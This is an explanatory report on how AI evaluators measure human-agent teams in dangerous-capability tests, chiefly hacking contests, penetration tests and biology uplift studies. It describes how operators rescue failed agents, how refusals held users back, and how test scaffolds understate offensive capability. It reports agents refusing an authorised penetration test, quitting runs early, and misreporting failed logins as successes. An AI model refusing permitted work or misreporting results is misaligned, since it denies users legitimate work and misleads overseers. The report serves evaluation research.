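# Measuring human-agent teams in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

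## What a test of an agent alone leaves out

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI system could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside evaluators often run their own. The results matter because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all published safety rules that depend on them. Many of these rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards.

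Many of these tests now concern agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal by themselves. The model only produces text, so a program called the scaffold runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes the next command. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or uses up its budget of time, steps or money. Usually, the tester gives one instruction at the start and nobody helps the agent after that.

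Scoring is simplest for a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a hacking exercise that the agent solves by finding a hidden string of text, the flag. The score is the share of challenges it solves. Newer tests give partial credit. Anthropic describes one of them, ExploitBench, in its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safeguards) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The agent receives a vulnerable version of V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build a working attack. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Anthropic used 41 flaws, with five attempts at each and up to 300 turns per attempt. Mythos 5.1 captured 11.80 flags on average.

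An uplift study, by contrast, tests people. Researchers give two groups the same task and the same ordinary tools, such as web search, and also give one group an AI system. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. The AI system has typically been a chatbot, which answers questions while the person does the work. Uplift studies suit biology, where much of the harmful work would happen in a laboratory and no program can check the result. Hacking takes place on computers, so an agent can attempt a whole task and a program can grade it.

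### Three conditions, three scores

Together, these two kinds of test involve three working conditions. The human score (H) is what people achieve with ordinary tools but no AI. The solo score (A) is what the agent achieves with no human help after the first instruction. The team score (T) is what an operator and an agent achieve together on the same tasks. The operator directs the agent, corrects it and supplies what it lacks.

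Uplift compares T with H. The team advantage compares T with A, and it can be negative. Synergy means T is higher than both H and A.

Professionals working with an AI agent can do better than professionals alone but worse than the agent alone. Suppose that professionals without AI solve 10 of 20 challenges, an agent alone solves 14, and professionals directing the agent solve 12. Researchers who ran only an uplift study would compare 12 with 10 and conclude that the AI helps, but they would not learn that the agent did better without its operators. Researchers who tested only the agent and the unaided professionals would compare 14 with 10, and would not learn that this group of operators lowered the agent's score.

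Each line of work has tended to collect only two of the three scores. Cyber benchmarks give A and sometimes H. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that two widely used sets of CTF challenges, Cybench and NYU CTF Bench, take their human baselines from measures such as the time of the first solve and overall team scores. Uplift studies give H and a version of T in which the AI is a chatbot, and they do not need A. Neither approach usually measures an attacker who directs an agent, restarts it when it stalls and tells it what it does not know. There are exceptions, including studies by the research organisation RAND, but some of the most careful work in the field has this gap.

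### The ARTEMIS study

Lin and colleagues compared agents with security professionals on a live network instead of on puzzles. They used the computer science network of a large research university, which has about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices) in 12 subnets. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each, gave each a virtual machine and an account with a student's permissions, and asked for at least ten hours of work. The agents worked from the same kind of machine. Six were existing combinations of scaffold and model, and two were versions of the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns jobs to sub-agents, and a triage module checks each finding before submission.

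The total score, S = Σ (TC + W), added up the technical complexity (TC) and severity (W) of each finding. Severity ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Technical complexity was the difficulty of detecting the vulnerability plus the difficulty of exploiting it. A participant who confirmed a vulnerability without exploiting it lost a fifth of the points for exploitation difficulty instead of gaining them all.

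| Who did the work | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
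| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 | – | – |
| A professional directing an agent | not run | – | – |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored all but the best of the ten professionals, whose median score was 59.0. Even the simple comparison of A with H therefore depends on which human's score is used as H. Lin and colleagues list conventional network scanners and attack programs as the professionals' tools. An assessor who wants to reuse these scores as H should still confirm that none of the professionals used an AI assistant, because the scores would then not measure humans working alone.

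Lin and colleagues did not test human-agent teams. To focus on full autonomy, they excluded semi-autonomous tools such as PentestGPT and CAI, which people and AI operate together. A researcher watched every agent run, but only to stop it if it became unsafe.

Several of the solo results would probably have been different with a human operator. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and found nothing, although ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models and met no refusals. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals worked for about ten hours. An operator who wanted results would have reworded the request, changed the scaffold or told the agent to continue.

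People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS, which handles graphical interfaces badly, found the same page but reported only minor faults in it and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful because it misread a redirect to the login page. The professionals gave up on an old server whose management page no modern browser would load, but ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that skips the security check and broke in. One professional noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it, while ARTEMIS sent a sub-agent to investigate each lead as it appeared.

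Lin and colleagues came closest to testing a team in a follow-up trial. They took four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the agent hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each level. The agent found all four at least once, but it found one, a flaw that exposed a login database, only with the most detailed hint. The researchers concluded that the agent had more trouble recognising where to look than carrying out the attack. Each hint was an intervention, meaning one act of help by an operator during a run. However, the hints came from people who already knew the answer, which a real operator usually doesn't know.

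Treating the sum of the two lists of findings as T assumes that an operator takes over the agent's discoveries without setting back their own work, discards its false reports and never steers it away from something useful. The study did not test these assumptions. Its models also date from 2025, and current ones are far stronger, so the study is now more useful as an example of a test design than as a guide to what agents can do.

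### What developers report now

Anthropic tests people and models together in biology. For Mythos 5.1, it ran a 16-hour exercise that teamed five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models. The teams planned how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered pathogen. This is a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for a harmful one that nobody can test directly. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

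That result gives T for two kinds of operator. The only evidence about H is opinion, as seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without the model. The account of the exercise includes no solo run of the same task, so the team advantage can't be calculated. The card also reports "uplift" scores from expert red teamers, people who try to draw harmful help out of the model. The biologists' median score was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. These scores are also judgements rather than measured differences between T and H.

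The practice continued with the next model, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced under two names, Fable for everyone, with strong biology and cyber safeguards, and Mythos for approved organisations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the biology results from the system card. Participants again had 16 hours. Of the 16 people in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Even so, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but wants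 to know what number would have crossed it and doubts that this method will give advance warning of a model that does.

Cybersecurity testing emphasizes the agent alone, even though Anthropic's own risk tiers refer to people. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help but still depends on human input to complete large-scale operations. In Tier 2, it conducts operations completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says it is getting closer to Tier 2. A solo score is directly relevant to Tier 2, while T is the relevant measure of what a Tier 1 model can do once it receives the human input it depends on.

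ExploitBench partly simulates an operator. In half of the 410 runs, whenever the model stopped early without full success, the software inserted a message telling it to keep trying. This reproduces the simplest thing an operator does, but none of the help that requires understanding the problem.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked categories of ability, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the biology risk, reports benchmark scores and tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, both of which measure the model without an operator. These results do not show whether OpenAI also tested Astra with people, and Anthropic's practice does not show what Google did with Gemini 4. The only firm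 finding is that Anthropic has team results in biology, in a form that cannot be compared with results for the agent alone.

### Why a solo score counts as a floor

Assessors who have only A usually read it as a lower bound on what a misuser could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. When a system completes a task, the tester knows that it can do at least that much, but when it fails, the tester knows only that this combination of prompt, tools and budget did not bring the ability out. Testers have no principled way to tell whether a better combination exists. In their example, a 2024 test of finding and exploiting memory errors in software, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the errors. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

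ARTEMIS is a similar case. Running GPT-5, it solved 48.6% of the Cybench challenges, while the simpler CyAgent scaffold, also running GPT-5, solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute that difference to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4. These were single runs, so the exact ratio means little, but a tester with only the CyAgent result would have badly underestimated what GPT-5 could do there.

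A human misuser can start an agent and leave it to work alone. If the misuser has the same agent and budget as in the test, that choice is worth A on average. The misuser can also choose to do something else, so the best available choice is worth at least A on average.

Each condition in that argument can fail. The misuser may not have the same agent. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, whereas the public received Fable 5.1, which on most products passes flagged cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Unless an attacker steals the model or defeats the safeguards, the Mythos score is higher than the attacker can reach. The task may also be easier than a real attack. In the ARTEMIS study, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. Finally, the argument assumes that operators make the best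 choice, which people do not always do. An operator who interrupts a good run or insists on a bad idea can score below A, so A is not a lower bound for the average operator.

Where the conditions do hold, the test result is only a lower bound on the model's abilities and doesn't show how far they extend. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that safeguards have to cover more than the abilities a test has demonstrated, by a margin that nobody can state with certainty. They add that for misuse, unlike for an AI system acting on its own, evaluators need only consider what people can get the model to do. This makes the problem easier, provided evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. A team test is one way to try to draw them out. Its result is still a lower bound, since more skilful operators might do better, but it is usually a more realistic one.

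### How much do people still add?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that looking at the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks". They object more broadly to what they call the replacement paradigm, the habit of comparing a lone AI with a lone human and calling a task solved when the AI wins. They want developers to screen models with cheap solo benchmarks, refine them with simulated users, and bring in real participants for models close to deployment. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, had already proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly, and argued that these can be harder and more realistic than existing tests. The main worry in both papers is economic, that because benchmarks steer research, rewarding the replacement of people will produce systems built to do it.

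Kulveit and colleagues write only one sentence about danger and report no measurements of it. They cite dangerous-capability tests as good practice because, they argue, these are in essence already tests of a human-AI team. That is true of an uplift study or Anthropic's biology exercises, but not of ExploitBench or the ARTEMIS comparison. The evidence they review from ordinary work is mixed. In one study, people and AI together appraised medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. Another found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

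The opposing view is that people now add little to a strong agent, because software does much of what an operator once did. A script can prompt the agent to continue, ARTEMIS summarises its own progress and resumes where it left off, and its triage module does some of the checking that a person would do. ARTEMIS also ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and a person who approved each step would slow them down. If this view is right, T will be close to A for the best models, and a trial with operators will cost a great deal to show a small difference.

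Anthropic's biology work counts against that view, at least for open-ended research. Its red teamers found that Mythos 5.1 gave over-optimistic plans until somebody challenged them, and that users who knew how to challenge the model caught errors that others carried forward. METR, an independent evaluator that tested the same model, found it especially strong where success is clear and feedback plentiful, and below expert level where the work called for judgement. How much a person adds may therefore depend on the task. An operator has less to offer when a program can confirm at once that an attack has worked, because the agent can correct itself, than an experienced person does when nobody can tell for weeks whether a plan is sound. This is an inference from solo scores and expert impressions, and the hint trials on the university network don't fit it neatly. The attacks there were easy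 enough to verify, but the agent still needed somebody to tell it where to look.

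## What people add to an agent and what they take away

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) shows in unusual detail how people both raised and lowered an AI system's results, using a hacking contest on a university campus. The researchers recorded how contestants used a chat assistant, and they also ran agents on the same challenges without human help. They then asked the developers of the best agent to help it with the challenges it had failed.

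### The contest and its scores

The contest lasted 24 hours and had 17 challenges. The organisers wrote all of them for the event, so a model was unlikely to have seen a published solution. The nine easy challenges were worth 300 points each, the six medium ones 500 and the two hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700. Of the 95 contestants, 41 took part in the study. Most of these participants were undergraduates, 17 had never entered a CTF contest before, and only three counted as experts by their own ratings.

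The researchers gave these contestants CTFriend, a chat assistant that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. It proposed commands and code, and the contestants ran them on their own machines and pasted back the output. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 people. One person labelled the conversations and relabelled 50 of them three weeks later, which checks the labels' consistency but not their accuracy.

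For the solo runs, the researchers combined the same three models with four scaffolds, making 12 configurations. Each had up to three attempts at every challenge, with a larger budget each time ($3, $5 and then $10 for Sonnet 4.5). The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each configuration solved.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
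| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent came from a team that had done well in a November 2025 contest for AI agents. With Sonnet 4.5, it scored 4,900 points, enough for second place on the human scoreboard, and cost $96.32 in model fees (the paper also gives $95.32). Tang and colleagues report that it ran for about four hours, but their average times per challenge, including failures, add up to nearly 15 hours.

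The human scoreboard does not give H, however, because many of the contestants had an AI assistant.

### Two more solves with an operator

The proprietary agent also has a collaborative mode, which Tang and colleagues call pair hacking. A person watches the agent's steps and can give it a hint, install a tool or perform an interaction for it, while the agent does most of the work. The developers used this mode on the five challenges the agent had failed, and it solved two of them. Its total rose to 14 of 17 challenges and 5,700 points, ahead of every human team. The team advantage was two challenges (T − A), or a ratio of 1.17 (T/A).

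Working alone, the agent failed one easy challenge, three medium ones and one hard one. The operators' help added 800 points, which can only have come from solving the easy challenge and one of the medium ones, so the hard one stayed unsolved.

Tang and colleagues describe one of the two rescues. It happened in a reverse-engineering challenge, where the solver works out what a program does without seeing its source code. The program opened a window and revealed the flag to anyone who typed the right password. The agent's machine had no display, so the program would not run, and the agent used its whole budget trying to fix that.

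An operator with reverse-engineering experience stepped in three times. The operator got the agent out of a loop by suggesting that it read the program's code instead of running it, and supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading. After the agent had checked how the program decrypted its secret, the operator prompted it to look more widely through the code. The agent then found thousands of calls to a random-number function, reproduced them and recovered the flag in a challenge that only one human team had solved.

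Only the challenges the agent failed went back to the developers, so the trial could raise the score but not lower it. An operator who had taken part in all 17 runs might have caused the agent to fail one of the 12 challenges it solved alone. The score of 14 describes a team whose human member steps in only after the agent has failed. An attacker can copy that method when failure is obvious, as it is in a CTF challenge, but less easily when nobody can tell whether the agent's work is any good.

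The researchers also did not run a solo retry as a control, so some of the gain could come from another attempt and a fresh budget. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading a hint's apparent effect can be without a control. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find a generated value on a small test network, complete eight further steps and then use the value. It often failed early because it kept trying to log in to one service when the information was on others. In each matched pair of runs, the agent received a hint that distinguished the services in one run and a message of the same length with no useful content in the other.

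With the hint, 82 of 87 runs succeeded, compared with 56 with the empty message. The hint clearly helped, but in 53 of the 82 successes, the matched run also succeeded without it. A tester who saw only the hinted runs would have greatly overestimated the hint's effect.

Luck is less likely to explain the contest result. The proprietary agent had already made up to three attempts at each of the five challenges, and none of the other 11 configurations had solved any of them. In the reverse-engineering case, any further attempt on that machine would also have lacked a display. The operators probably made the difference there, although a solo run on a machine with a display would have been a fairer comparison.

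They were also unusually well placed to help, because they had built the agent and knew how it tended to behave and the limits of its tools. At least one of them also knew reverse engineering. Most people who direct an agent will know less about it. Five challenges are also too few to estimate a rescue rate, the share of an agent's failures that an operator can turn into solves. With two successes in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to about 85%.

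### Expert help and repairs

The password list in the reverse-engineering case was widely available and took no hacking skill to supply, but knowing that the agent should read the code instead of running it took some hacking skill. Both count as interventions, but they have different implications for a risk assessment.

If a person's help only repairs the environment, the test may be at fault. If the agent's machine had included a display and access to the file, A might have been higher and the team advantage smaller. An attacker running the same agent on an ordinary computer would not have met either obstacle. But some obstacles also exist outside the test. For example, some of the contest's challenges involved hardware, and an agent may need somebody to handle a physical device. An assessor should remove the obstacles the test created before measuring A, and count help with the remaining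 ones as part of T.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often each kind of help would be useful. The researchers read the records of 200 failed runs by five hacking systems. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, mistyped a command or misread its output. When the researchers gave one system the missing tool instructions, its success rate on a set of web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. In the other 58% of failed runs, the agent had what it needed but planned badly. It forgot passwords it had found, committed too soon to one line of attack, or kept exploring without attacking.

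The balance depended on the length of the task. Better tools resolved 68% of the failures when an attack took one to three steps. But 79% of the failures persisted regardless of the tools on a network where an attack took five to ten steps. Operators will therefore tend to act as technicians in a test of short challenges, and will have more chances to act as strategists in a test with long attacks.

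Software can also do some of the strategist's work. Deng and colleagues added a component that estimates how hard each line of attack is and abandons the unpromising ones, and the rate of planning failures fell from 58% to 27%. An operator's judgement adds less to an agent that already has such a component.

The table sets out the main kinds of help and what each demands of the operator.

| Kind of help | Example | What the operator needs |
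|---|---|---|
| Repairing the environment | Supplying a file that a firewall blocked | Access and ordinary computer skills |
| Breaking a loop | Stopping repeated attempts to run a program that cannot run | Attention, and enough knowledge to see that the effort is futile |
| Supplying facts | Explaining which service on a network does what | Knowledge of the target |
| Changing the method | Suggesting that the agent read the code instead | Expertise in the task |
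| Taking over a step | Performing an interaction that the agent's tools do not support | Skill at that step, which may be slight |

A person who gives an agent facts can end up giving it the answer. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose organisers rejected a supposedly autonomous solution because a person had told the agent which weaknesses to exploit and how. The organisers could no longer tell which steps the agent had discovered. The same problem arises in a team test if the operator already knows the solution, as in the hint trials with ARTEMIS.

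Evidence from ordinary work suggests that operators mostly supply information and judgement. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model of that name, includes a survey in which people who built the model with agents recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. A person's help got the work moving again in 76% of cases, and the agent recovered by itself in 23%. The help was usually added context or clearer requirements (35.2% of all cases) or a diagnosis or change of method (34.7%). People edited part of the work in 3.2% of cases and took it over in 0.7%. The agents did not carry the lessons forward, so later tasks needed similar diagnoses.

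These are people's recollections of their own project, and the work was AI development, not hacking. They also cannot show what the agent would have done with more time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the same limit. It found that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, but some of those tasks might have succeeded without it. Still, both reports date from September 2026 and cover much newer agents than those in the contest, and in both, people often intervened.

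Some interventions only make up for an incomplete first instruction. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who corrected an agent partway through ordinary web tasks because they had not said what they wanted. Participants who asked for toothpaste, for instance, often named a brand only after they saw the agent choose one they disliked. A log would record that correction as help, even though a fuller first instruction would have made it unnecessary. Testers usually write the instruction for a solo run carefully, so counting interventions can exaggerate what an operator adds to A.

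### How people lower the score

The contest's chat logs contain many weak first instructions. Before the event, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but during it the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a request such as "solve this". Tang and colleagues graded 1,430 prompts and rated only 329 high and 537 low. A low rating meant that the prompt gave little or no information, context or constraints.

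Delegating a whole task is not harmful in itself, since a solo test does the same. The problem was that many contestants stayed involved without contributing. They typically ran a suggested command and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions, although most had said beforehand that they would want to understand a command before running it. A person who works this way only passes commands and output between the model and the computer. An agent does this faster and can choose its own next step.

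People with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for people with little experience, and used deliberate prompting techniques far more often. The novices also ran into more AI errors, including 91% of the refusals. One was refused after asking for a named target's social security number. These are correlations, and people who are good with AI may also be better at solving puzzles in general. However, 64% of those who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI still reached middling or high scores, which suggests that skill with AI helps by itself.

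On the harder challenges, people who knew little about security could get stuck for long periods. They left out something important at the start, the assistant took a wrong approach, and they followed it through one failed fix after another. Their messages then got worse, with requests such as "give the flag" that gave the assistant even less information. Some of the lowest-scoring teams resubmitted the same challenge in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. Independent attempts might have helped, but each new answer followed on from the failed ones.

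Tang and colleagues call this behaviour answer shopping and report that it succeeded 13% of the time, about half the novices' usual rate. But their appendix defines the same variable as the share of cases that ended in failure, which would reverse the conclusion. The figure is therefore unreliable, although the behaviour itself is well documented.

People in a second contest showed similar habits. Xi and colleagues used a language model to label 48 conversations between contestants and chatbots. In 29, the contestant left the problem-solving to the chatbot and mainly asked for solutions. These conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. Blind repetition appeared in 26 conversations and checking of results in only 19. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 12 of the 15 conversations they inspected.

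Tang and colleagues conclude that the people were often the bottleneck, not the model's reasoning. But the agents in their comparison differed from the chat assistant in two ways. They had no human partner, and they could run commands themselves, which the chat assistant could not do on a contestant's machine. The scaffold alone can make a very large difference, as the solo results with Sonnet 4.5 show. The logs show how people can waste a model's ability, but we can't tell from the contest how many points this lost them.

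*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, though with older models and exam questions instead of hacking. It put the same 396 questions to people alone, models alone and people who could chat with a model. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. People using the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B did not do significantly worse in mathematics than Llama alone.

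The conversations suggest why. A person who rephrases a question may leave out details that a benchmark always includes, which lowers the score, but may also notice a mistake in the model's reasoning, which raises it. A weak model makes more mistakes to notice. GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 percentage points on average when the models worked alone, but by only 9 when people used them, or 5 when those people had tried the question themselves first. An improvement in A from one model to the next may therefore overstate the improvement in T, at least for unskilled users.

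People can also pass their own mistakes on to the model. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) report preliminary results from a study in which people gave an initial answer and then worked with a chatbot. Poorer initial answers led to poorer advice and worse final results, because the model tended to build on the person's reasoning instead of correcting it. An operator who confidently suggests the wrong vulnerability could mislead a hacking agent in the same way, although the study did not test agents.

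Even correct advice can make an agent perform worse. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examines coding agents that received advice from a second model while they worked. Some runs that would have succeeded without advice failed with it. In nearly all of these cases, the advice was right, but the agent followed only part of it. Advice could also distract an agent from the main problem with side issues, such as configuring its environment.

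The effect of a hint can also depend on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, keeping the task and the hint's wording and timing the same. The hint had helped the older model, but it made the newer one less likely to find the value it needed. Operators who learned to work with older agents may therefore have habits that no longer help, and a team advantage measured on one model may not carry over to its successor.

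The stronger teams in the contest tended to hand whole challenges to the assistant early on, when it could collect the easy points, and later to break the remaining problems into smaller parts and become more involved themselves. Lower-scoring teams instead moved from specific questions to vague ones such as "What should I try next?"

One strong team got further on a hard hardware challenge than the three agents whose logs the researchers examined, because its members kept asking pointed questions and adding their own knowledge. On a coding challenge, the same team only pasted in the description, and the assistant did no better than the agents had alone.

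## How much teams have outscored agents so far

In the campus contest, operators' help led to two more solved challenges, which is one of the few direct measurements of a team advantage. Most other studies lack either A or T, but they can still bound the team advantage, as long as the reader keeps track of which scores each study measured.

### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 people. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI. Participants had eight hours to work on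 challenges that formed three attack chains, each a complete operation from first step to last. The trial measured H, and T for people using a chatbot, but not A.

Most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Even the 18-point figure is imprecise. If novices made up half of the participants, each group had about 39 novices, and the margin of error could be as large as 22 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

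Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so completion rates for those chains are weak evidence of whether AI helped. Results for individual questions are more informative, and they show that novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or a reason to carry on, but did not make every later step easier. Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of these participants needed three or more follow-up messages. An attacker who knew how to avoid refusals might have done better with the same models.

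RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking.

| Condition | 2025 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (2026) |
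|---|---|---|
| People using a chatbot (T) | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not run |
| Agent with minimal help (close to A) | Not run | Solved every challenge, each in under an hour |
| Operator directing an agent throughout (T) | Not run | Not run |

The two results differ in more than the age of the models. The 2025 models could only advise a person, who had to carry out each step, while Claude Code ran its own commands. The people also differed: the earlier ones were recruited participants, and the later ones were researchers who already knew the challenges. To separate these effects, RAND would have needed to run an agent on a 2025 model or give a new group of novices a 2026 chatbot. The campus contest suggests the change to an agent matters a good deal by itself, since the best agent there did well with a 2025 model.

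Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is a reasonable inference because the prompts were so simple, but no novices took part in the retest. A novice would also have had to deal with hung processes (programs that stop responding and leave the agent waiting), which the researchers worked around for the agent. These interventions mean the result is not strictly a solo score, but it is probably close to one, because a timer in the scaffold could do much the same thing.

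Another problem is that, in one run, an AI model found and used the progress that a different model had already made on a target machine, which saved it time and money. The researchers present this as a new risk, because real attackers could exploit the remains of earlier break-ins. It also means that at least one run did not start from a clean machine, so its measured time and cost are too low.

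The retest leaves the size of the team advantage unknown, and a trial with skilled operators on the same challenges would not have revealed much more. The agent had already solved them all, so a team could have improved on its results only by saving time or money. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests would be harder for the agent and leave an operator more to contribute.

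### Who gained most in Hack The Box's contests

Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking exercises and training, has published results from much larger groups. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the analysis covered 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. The contest therefore gives H and T, but not A, because nobody ran the same agents unattended. Some AI teams may also have supervised their agents so lightly that their scores were effectively the agents' solo scores.

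Two press reports give nearly opposite accounts of who benefited, but both are accurate because they mainly cover different measures. Help Net Security focuses on how many challenges the teams solved, and reports that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams and shrank as skill rose. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) is mainly about how fast the teams worked, and reports that AI helped elite teams and hindered rookies.

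| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed of AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times as high | Slightly slower |
| Lower-ranked teams | The largest advantage | 12.5% slower |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times as high | Three to four times as fast |

Weaker teams could solve more challenges with an agent and still have a lower average speed, because the average covers only the challenges a team finished. With an agent, a weak team may slowly finish a challenge it would otherwise have abandoned, which lowers its average. Mitchell also mentions agents stuck in unproductive loops, which would slow a team down without helping it solve more. Mitchell's account also says that AI teams overall completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time, but an assessor should not rely on this figure because it fits neither the 3.2 nor the lower average speed.

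The ratio of 3.2 is a poor estimate of what AI added, because the teams chose whether to use it. Only 46% of the human-only teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 73% of the AI teams. If the human-only group contained more casual entrants, they would have lowered its average. Few casual entrants reach the top 5%, so the ratio would shrink there even if AI helped weak and strong teams equally. The comparison at the top also includes few teams, about six with AI and 48 without if Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group.

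The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. But there were 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams, and the best of the larger group will usually score higher even when the two groups are equally good. So the gap is weaker evidence that expertise still matters than Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* suggests. All 120 AI teams failed to solve the same three challenges, which is more telling. With late-2025 agents, some problems were therefore beyond both the agent and the people overseeing it, although at least one human-only team could solve them.

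Hack The Box's 2026 contest, Project Nightfall, had no separate human-only group. Hack The Box counted 54 teams that had registered accounts for agents, with 93 such accounts in all. These teams included 17 of the top 25 but only 16 of the next 75. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. The company accepts that this does not prove that agents caused the strong results, and *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests that the best teams had already made AI part of how they work. The figures also record which account submitted a flag, which may not be the account that did the work, and they give neither A nor a usable T.

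Neither contest tested the brief's conclusion that AI is most valuable when people who understand the problem direct it, because neither compared directed agents with undirected ones. The conclusion may still be true, but the company behind the brief has a commercial interest in it, since it trains both people and agents.

Contest scores are also becoming less useful as a source of H. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of data from the hacking competitions that Carnegie Mellon University runs for learners. Starting in 2023, scores bunched together and people solved challenges faster than past variation would explain, with sharp changes up to 2026. The paper also reports early signs that some entrants leave AI agents to compete unsupervised. An assessor who takes H from a recent scoreboard needs to know how the organisers kept AI out.

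### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

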